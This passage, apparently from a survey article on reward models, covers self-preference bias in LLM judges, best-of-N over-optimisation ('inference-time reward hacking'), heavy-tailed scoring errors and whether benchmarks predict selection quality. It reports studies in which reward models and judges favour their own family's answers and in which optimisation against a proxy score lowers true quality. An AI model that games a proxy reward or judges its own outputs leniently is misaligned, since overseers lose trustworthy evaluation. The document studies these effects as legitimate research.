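Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4 rank next to each other overall, but Haiku is 57 places higher in coding and Grok-4 is 57 places higher in mathematics. A correction based on overall ratings would bring their scores closer together on programming prompts, even though voters favour Haiku there. The gaps in rank may exaggerate the difference, since many models in the middle of a leaderboard can have similar ratings.

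The correction can introduce errors into accurate scores. Suppose a code model beats a general model on 70% of programming prompts and 40% of other prompts, and a third of Arena's prompts are about programming. The code model then wins half the votes overall, so the two have equal ratings. On a set of programming prompts, a perfect preference model would imply a 70% win rate for the code model. The formula would give a mismatch of 0.4, and the offset would remove the code model's real advantage.

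Zhu and colleagues tried a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt. Skywork-Reward's mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, and the separate offsets raised its RM-Bench average from 71.4 with a single offset to 72.3. But they don't mention using separate ratings for each kind of prompt. If they used the overall ratings throughout, some of the mismatch could be a real difference in ability. Arena's subject leaderboards would be better targets.

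The ratings also change over time. Between two versions of the leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO shrank from 57 points to 38. Repeating the correction with the newer ratings barely changed the RM-Bench average but reduced the gain on chat from 5.2 points to 3.8.

### Do preference models favour their relatives?

A preference model usually starts as a language model, so it may score answers from that model or others in its family too high. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with preference models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. The preference models all ranked the same answers, which eight language models had written to 977 prompts, so differences in answer quality couldn't explain why the rankings differed.

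Each group of preference models ranked answers from its own base model, or from that model's relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did. This pattern remained among preference models trained on the same data. Training on Tulu's preference data also increased the preference for Tulu's answers.

These rankings were made for evaluation. Malik and colleagues also ran best-of-16 selection with 113 preference models, but one language model wrote all the candidates, so any bias toward answers from related models couldn't affect which model's answer was chosen.

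The base models may be part of the cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that preference models that started from Llama reward systematically different values than those that started from Gemma. It traces these differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to words.

Answers from unrelated models can also get the bonus. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured how probable each one was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model resembles that model's writing. The correlation between this resemblance and the preference score, whether positive or negative, averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. That corresponds to about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4–16% in the stronger cases. The experiment measured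 only scores and did not involve selecting among experts.

### Evidence from prompted judges

Most research on family preference concerns prompted judges, and it too comes from evaluation. A simple test can mislead, because a judge may choose its relative's answers for the good reason that they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The judges never saw answers they had written themselves. The table shows each family's share of wins, with ties counting as half:

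| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with a related judge, by 3 to 8 points. The Yi judge gave its own family about the same share of wins as it gave the others, so the simple test would have missed its bias. But Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them a much smaller share. Familiar wording may explain much of the effect, which shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for the probability each judge assigned to the answers.

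Self-preference can persist even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on tasks where a program could check their decisions. GPT-5 judged 97% of the requirements on a coding benchmark correctly. But it was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass a failed requirement in its own answer as in an unrelated model's. This may be because a model that misunderstands a problem misunderstands it again when checking the solution. On an instruction-following benchmark, self-preference was strongest when judges compared two answers directly, which is the format most similar to choosing among answers.

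Hiding the author's name does little to prevent self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8% of the bias in medical evaluations. Some self-preference is justified, because models that are good at a task are generally accurate judges of it, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025).

The size and direction of the bias depend on the judge. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama and Mistral judges, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none for any of the three models that wrote the answers. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families when judging child safety.

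Even a real bias may not change a ranking of models. When *CoEval* (2026) excluded judges from the same company as the model under test, every ranking stayed the same. Selecting individual answers is probably more sensitive to bias, because each prompt requires a separate choice and a small bonus can decide the close ones. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise results relative to a panel balanced across model families.

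A taste that all the models share may matter more than any preference for text from related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a person's text and a language model's text about the same product, paper or film. These were actual choices, but not between competing experts' answers. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. If newer models behave similarly, using judges from several model families could cancel out each judge's preference for related models, but it would not remove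 the shared preference for GPT-4's style.

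## Why can choosing from more candidates give a worse answer?

The highest-scoring candidate is very good, badly overrated or some of both. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding an excellent answer, but also the chance of finding one that the preference model badly overrates. When overrated answers are chosen too often, the true quality of the chosen answers falls while their scores keep rising, which is called over-optimisation.

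Suppose one answer in a hundred includes an impressive invented fact, and the preference model scores all such answers above all honest ones. The chance that at least one candidate includes an invented fact is 4% with 4 candidates, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500. Best-of-N returns an answer with an invented fact whenever the candidates include one, however well the preference model ranks the honest answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth and so pays too much.

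### How selection concentrates on the highest scores

If we rank all the answers a language model might write to a prompt by preference score, each answer has a quantile $u$, the share of answers that score lower. For example, an answer at $u = 0.98$ outscores 98% of the others. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the answers at quantile $u$. With a perfect preference model, $Q(u)$ would rise all the way up to $u = 1$.

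A candidate at quantile $u$ wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has the probability density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging $Q$ with these weights gives the expected true quality of the selected answer:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u) \, N u^{N-1} \, du$$

With one candidate, every quantile has the same weight, and $V(1)$ is the quality of a random answer. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top quantiles. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-N on this identity and credits the derivation to Khalaf and colleagues.

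Here is a case in which the preference model is useful for most answers but wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Quality is the chance that an answer is correct:

| Position in the score ranking | Quality |
|---|---|
| Lower half | 0.3 |
| From the median to the 98th percentile | 0.7 |
| Top 2% | 0.2 |

The winner falls in the lower half with probability $0.5^N$ and below the 98th percentile with probability $0.98^N$. Adding up the three parts of the integral gives

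$$V(N) = 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.98^N - 0.4 \times 0.5^N$$

| Candidates (N) | Winner in the lower half | Winner in the top 2% | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0% | 28% | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0% | 48% | 0.46 |
| 128 | 0% | 92% | 0.24 |

The first few candidates help because they make the winner unlikely to come from the weak lower half. By N = 5 that risk is almost gone, and further candidates mainly raise the chance of picking an overrated answer from the top 2%. From N = 27 onwards, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random.

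The effect of a single extra candidate shows why the peak is at 5. The newcomer changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. If it lifts the winner from the lower half to the upper half, quality rises by 0.4, and if it lifts the winner past the 98th percentile, quality falls by 0.5. (A newcomer that does both at once lowers quality by 0.1.) Weighting each change by its probability gives

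$$V(N+1) - V(N) = 0.4 \times 0.5^N \times 0.5 \; - \; 0.5 \times 0.98^N \times 0.02$$

Adding a fifth candidate gains 0.0125 and loses 0.0092, for a net gain of 0.0033. Adding a sixth gains only 0.0063 and loses 0.0090, for a net loss of 0.0027.

This flaw is hard to see in ranking accuracy. In the example, a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 68% of the time. If the top 2% were as good as the rest of the upper half, the figure would be 70%. So a flaw that makes best-of-32 worse than chance lowers ranking accuracy by only two points. It also has little effect when N is small. If the flaw affects the top-scoring share $\delta$ of answers, the probability of selecting one of them is $1 - (1 - \delta)^N$, which stays small until N approaches $1/\delta$.

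A decline requires $Q$ to fall somewhere. If $Q$ never falls, extra candidates never lower the expected quality.

As N grows, true quality can change direction more than once. It doesn't in the example, but if the top 0.1% of answers had a quality of 0.9, $V(N)$ would peak at N = 5, fall to 0.32 at around N = 140 and then climb towards 0.9. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion that true quality changes direction at most once is therefore not true in general. Gui and colleagues proved a more general rule, that $V$ changes direction at most as many times as $Q$. If there is a single peak, a developer can stop at the first N where one more candidate doesn't help, but if there are several, this could mean stopping too early.

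The same concentration affects pools of different experts, so a bias that seems moderate in pairs can decide most selections from a large pool. Suppose two experts write equally good answers, whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the preference model then adds 0.6 to one expert's scores because of its style. That expert wins 66% of comparisons between one answer from each, but it writes 84% of the answers in the top 1% of scores, from which best-of-N draws many of its winners when N is large.

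### Over-optimisation in a controlled experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they instead used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

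The researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters generated the candidates, and a small preference model chose the winner. The researchers treated the gold model's score as the winner's true quality. Because the gold model also supplied the training labels, any gap between the two models' scores came from the small model's imperfect learning.

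They measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence, which here describes how far best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers away from what the language model would write without selection. The formula follows from the density of the winner's quantile:

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log \left( N u^{N-1} \right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for 10, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once N is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

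Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, later proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each half the time. Returning the better answer every time gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, and drawing more candidates can't raise it further. The formula gives 1.4 for 10 candidates and keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same answer twice among the N candidates, as with long answers to open-ended requests. The curves of Gao and colleagues can still be read as curves of quality against N, because the formula depends only on N.

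In their experiment, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$\text{gold score} = d \, (a - b \, d)$$

The score starts at 0, the average for answers without selection. The constant $a$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back to its starting level at $d = a/b$. These are the values for an invented preference model with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$:

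| Candidates (N) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten candidates. Quality then stays close to its peak over a wide range of N and declines slowly, because $d$ grows slowly with N. With these values, a developer who draws 1,000 candidates instead of 100 loses little quality but pays ten times as much.

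Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates. The curve then accurately predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000, which suggests that the decline is regular and not an accident of a few prompts.

As the preference models grew larger, $b$ fell smoothly and the best achievable gold score rose. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't.

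The size of the language model that wrote the candidates mattered less. Answers from a model with 6 billion parameters were better to begin with and improved less through selection than those from a model with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning against the same preference models also caused over-optimisation, but it followed a different curve and happened at much larger KL divergences. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

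Individual prompts are much less regular than the averages. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a preference model of only 12 million parameters:

| Candidates (N) | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
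| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 candidates, the system chose the usual solution, but with 30 or more it chose stranger answers that the small model scored higher. In the last row, the gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge, though most people probably wouldn't. This is a limit of the method, because "gold" means only that the researchers treated this model's scores as the truth.

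The experiment therefore leaves out the errors that arise when labels don't match what people want. The gold model also labeled every pair without noise, and all the models used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Both factors probably made over-optimisation milder than it would be with human labels. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with other models and, in some runs, flipped labels to imitate disagreement between people. Their preference models had 44 million parameters and chose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs, true quality again rose and then fell.

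### What kind of error makes quality fall?

Overrating the winner isn't enough to make quality fall. Gao and colleagues considered the case in which the preference score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected quality of an answer is then a fixed share of its score's lead over the average:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

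If quality and error both have a variance of 1, each accounts on average for half of the top score's lead over the mean. With 100 candidates, that lead averages about 3.5 points, with about 1.8 from each. With 1,000 candidates, it averages about 4.6 points, with 2.3 from each. The answer chosen from 1,000 is more overrated but also better, so a widening gap between score and quality doesn't prove that adding candidates has made the chosen answer worse.

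The gold scores in the experiment fell, so the errors can't have followed this pattern. Gao and colleagues suspected that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the preference model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. This explanation fits the known bias towards long answers, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it directly.

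Gui and colleagues worked out how the result depends on the distribution of the errors, assuming that quality has upper and lower limits and that the errors are independent of it. A very high score can come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with a slightly larger one, so the result depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and half of all answers are right, with a quality of 1, while half are wrong, with a quality of 0. A right answer scores 8 if its error is 7, and a wrong answer scores 8 if its error is 8. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 7 is about 1,800 times as likely as an error of 8, so an answer that scores 8 is almost certainly right. If errors follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, where the likelihood of a large error falls by the same factor with each extra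 point, an error of 7 is only 2.7 times as likely. The ratio is even smaller for a heavy-tailed distribution, where large errors are much more common. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 1.7.

The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right:

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
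| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

As N grows, the winner's score rises, so lower rows of the table apply. With normal errors, the winner keeps becoming more likely to be right, although each further gain takes many more candidates. With Laplace errors, its chance of being right levels off at 73%, well above random choice. With heavy-tailed errors, that chance eventually falls back to 50%, the same as random choice, because an extreme score no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In this example the best number of candidates is 11. According to the formula of Gui and colleagues, about 66% of selected answers are right at N = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000.

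Their simulations, which drew up to 512 candidates and varied the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, agreed with the theory. Quality never clearly declined as candidates were added when the errors followed a normal or Laplace distribution, but it did at every correlation when they followed a Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the heaviest tail, quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation was 0.5. When the correlation was 0.95, it peaked at 32 and then fell less. A more accurate preference model thus delays and reduces the decline but doesn't remove its cause, the heavy-tailed errors.

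Even if 99.9% of the scoring errors are normally distributed and only 0.1% are heavy-tailed, the heavy-tailed errors produce nearly all the extreme scores once there are enough candidates. Picking the highest-scoring answer is then no better than picking one at random. But this takes more candidates than most systems would ever generate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) earlier proved a similar result for reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a trained model can get arbitrarily high scores while its answers are no better than before training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes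 a target.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing preference models, and their results were consistent with light-tailed errors. If this is typical, heavy tails may not be the main cause of over-optimisation in practice. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory predicts that answer quality improves steadily or levels off as candidates are added.

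### Errors that are larger for bad answers

Scoring errors often depend on an answer's quality. Wrong answers range from obvious nonsense, which scores very low, to polished mistakes, which can outscore a plain correct answer. Right answers to the same question may resemble each other more, so their scores vary less.

This difference can make selection worse than random even when all the errors are normal. Suppose half of the answers are right, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Right answers score higher on average, and the preference model ranks 67% of pairs correctly. But the highest scores come mostly from wrong answers:

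| Score | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 2% |

A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the average for right answers, which almost never reach it, but only 2.5 above the average for wrong answers. Best-of-N is most accurate with three candidates, when it selects a right answer 59% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 47% with 10 candidates, which is worse than choosing at random, and to about 11% with 100.

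Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of quality, the quality of the selected answer approaches that level as N grows. Selection therefore keeps improving if the errors vary most for the best answers, but best-of-N ends up choosing the worst answers if the errors vary most for those. Unlike with independent heavy-tailed errors, the top scores in that second case are still informative, but they indicate low quality.

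They tested both directions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. When errors grew with quality, more candidates always helped. When errors shrank with quality, adding candidates eventually lowered the quality of the selected answer in four of six settings. In one of these, the preference model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations. The other two settings, which had the highest correlation between score and quality, showed no decline by N = 512, although the theory predicts one for larger N. The simulations show that a decline can happen but don't measure how often it does. In Gui and colleagues' tests of real preference models, failures among the top scores were rare and occurred in code generation.

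The same effect can undermine a learned safety filter, because the few unsafe answers that pass it may be chosen more often as the number of candidates grows. However, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) found that this trend reversed with a different preference model.

### How much selection can the training data support?

A preference model trained on more comparisons should make fewer errors and tolerate a larger N. Gao and colleagues found this in general but couldn't describe the effect of data with a simple curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The greatest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

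$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the system allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If $K$ is small, the system doesn't search enough to use what the preference model has learned. If $\log M$ is small, further searching has nothing reliable to go on.

They derived this from a simple model in which the quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is on average at most $\sigma \sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean. A dataset of $M$ comparisons can contain at most $2M$ different answers. If only a share $p$ of them is relevant to a given prompt, the data provide information about $2pM$ answers on average, and no method can expect to do better than the best of these. This gives the upper limit

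$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min(K, \log(1 + 2pM))}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and $p$ is 0.01. The data then cover about 200 relevant answers, and the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations. Best-of-N reaches the matching KL divergence at about 550 candidates, so a larger N can't raise the limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 3.9 standard deviations and the matching N to about 5,400. Ten times the data justifies up to ten times as many candidates but raises the limit by only 20%.

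The upper limit might be too high. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method that achieves a gain of the same form, but it compares every pair within a small set of answers, and $M$ comparisons are enough for a set of only about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. On this more cautious estimate, ten times the data supports about three times as many candidates.

To test the formula, the researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold preference model. It labeled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. The researchers trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each model, the researchers took the highest average gold score at any N and compared how well different functions of $M$ fitted these peaks.

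The table shows the share of variation that each function explained for best-of-N. In the rows with noisy labels, the less-preferred answer sometimes won, and about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

| Preference model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
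| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. The two functions fitted almost equally well for the smallest preference model, with $\log M$ slightly better when its labels were noisy. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. Under either function, each doubling of the data adds only a little.

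The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit may come partly from the greater variety of prompts. More comparisons on the same few prompts might help less. The gold scores weren't exactly normal on the four prompts the researchers examined, which suggests that the formula doesn't depend closely on normality.

To choose N, they recommend letting the KL divergence grow in step with $\log M$. Since the divergence is close to $\log N - 1$ for large N, N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula gives how fast N should grow, not what N should be. It also limits the best possible gain without predicting the N at which a particular preference model will start to do harm, which could be much smaller.

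The experiment doesn't show how to choose the best number of candidates, N, in advance, because the researchers used the gold scores to find it for each model. A developer would have to measure true quality at several values of N on a sample of prompts. After collecting more comparisons and retraining the preference model, the developer could try a larger N, but would need to measure again.

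## Can a preference model's failures be seen before it is used?

Developers usually choose a preference model by its accuracy on a benchmark. That accuracy is an average over many pairs of answers, whereas best-of-N depends on the few answers with the highest scores. In published tests, a benchmark that closely resembles the intended task usually shows which preference models select well on average. To find out whether a particular model does harm, and at what N the harm begins, a developer has to label some answers and check the ones the model ranks highest.

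### Benchmark scores and best-of-N results

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five areas, the preference model scores four answers to each prompt, one good and three flawed. It passes only if the good answer gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth area has prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow". The preference model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, without strongly favoring one correct color over another.

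Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well a preference model selects answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning and general instructions. Each of 113 preference models then chose one answer per prompt. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. The researchers had checked that the RewardBench 2 prompts did not overlap with widely used benchmarks, so the correlation is unlikely to come from shared questions.

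The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer usually chooses among a few good ones. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation $r$ in the full group becomes

$$r' = \frac{r u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

in a smaller group whose benchmark scores have $u$ times the original spread. With $r$ = 0.87 and a third of the spread, the correlation falls to 0.51. The benchmark would still be useful for ruling out bad models, but a lead of one or two points would mean little.

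The averages also hide differences between tasks. Scores on the mathematics prompts predicted selection in mathematics and programming especially well. The benchmark predicted results less well on IFEval and on PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the existing models, 84.1, but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by Arena users and measures how often a preference model agrees with them. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model. This let the researchers plot how often a preference model selected a correct answer from N answers, for every N from 1 to 32. On the programming prompts, many of the preference models from 2024 showed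 over-optimisation.

However, Frick and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts results in training, not in selection. They used each of nine preference models to choose better and worse answers for training a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies. Accuracy on the benchmark's human votes was the best predictor of the copies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each preference model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggested that a language model in training can exploit any weak area in the preference model.

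A preference model that works well in training won't necessarily work well for selecting answers, and vice versa. Malik and colleagues used 17 preference models for reinforcement learning and found that all the reasonably good ones, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68, led to similar results. Some high-scoring models did badly because they had started from a different base model than the language model being trained. In best-of-N selection, benchmark scores still correlated with results despite the same mismatch.

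### Why some benchmarks predict better than others

The correlation can be high even in a narrow field if the benchmark contains the kind of mistakes the candidates will make. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) studies tool calling, in which a language model picks a function, such as a weather lookup, and fills in its parameters. Its benchmark, FC-RewardBench, pairs 1,500 correct calls with incorrect ones that 25 language models produced. Most of the errors are small, such as setting the number of players to 5 instead of 6.

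The researchers ran best-of-32 with 11 preference models, six language models and five sets of tool-calling tasks. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and selection results averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the language model. Part of the correlation may reflect a gap between the eight general preference models, which mostly did poorly on tool calls, and the three that the researchers had trained for tool calling.

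The benchmark uses only single requests, and its results don't reliably apply to longer conversations. On a separate leaderboard, selection with the largest ToolRM model improved multi-turn accuracy for all five Qwen3 language models but lowered it for all four xLAM-2 models. The largest drop was from 67.0% to 61.6%, in an 8-billion-parameter model whose overall accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.5%. Some of the drop may come from the more random sampling that best-of-N needs, because in the baseline each model always took the most probable next word.

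Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, got a much weaker result for individual tastes. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about art, lifestyle and society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet a particular user's stated criteria and one to avoid them. Six preference models then chose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model graded the chosen answers against the user's criteria. The table gives averages over the three subjects:

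| Preference model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 |

The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.26. With six models, a random order would give a correlation at least that high about a third of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in selection. Without it, the correlation would be 0.70. The result is too uncertain to show that benchmarks can't predict selection for personal tastes, but it gives little reason to rely on them for this.

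The two settings differ in several ways that could explain the gap. A tool call is right or wrong for everyone, but the preference models in the study of personal tastes received no information about the user, so they could only guess what that person wanted. The pairs in FC-RewardBench contain ordinary mistakes by the same kinds of language model that later wrote the candidates. In Personalized RewardBench, a strong model wrote the benchmark's polished answers and a very small one wrote the candidates, so being able to tell two polished answers apart may not help much in choosing among 16 weak ones.

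The subject of the benchmark also seems to matter. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions about ten cultures and had each of 20 preference models pick the best of 16 answers. The benchmark's rankings of the models agreed well with the quality of the answers they picked on three tests of cultural knowledge. Rankings from a general benchmark translated into many languages agreed only weakly.

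### Looking at the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues tested the upper tail directly. They took the 32-answer sets from PPE and the scores of 13 preference models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, precise instructions and programming. This gives 65 pairings of a preference model with a task. For each pairing, they compared the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with all 32:

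$$\text{tail excess} = \text{share correct in the top 4} - \text{share correct in all 32}$$

If 60% of the top four answers and 50% of the whole set are correct, the tail excess is 0.10. A negative value means that the answers the preference model scores highest are correct less often than answers chosen at random.

The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairings, all of them in programming. The table shows the best number of candidates for each and how much the share of correct answers fell between that point and N = 32:

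| Preference model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Fall by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

Choosing from 32 programs with Starling-7B, instead of taking the first one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Four of the six models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so choosing with them made results worse from the second candidate onwards. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear version of the classic pattern, in which quality rises and then falls.

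The losses would be smaller on a typical set of programming tasks, because Frick and colleagues mostly kept prompts that the language model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. When all the answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong, the choice among them makes no difference.

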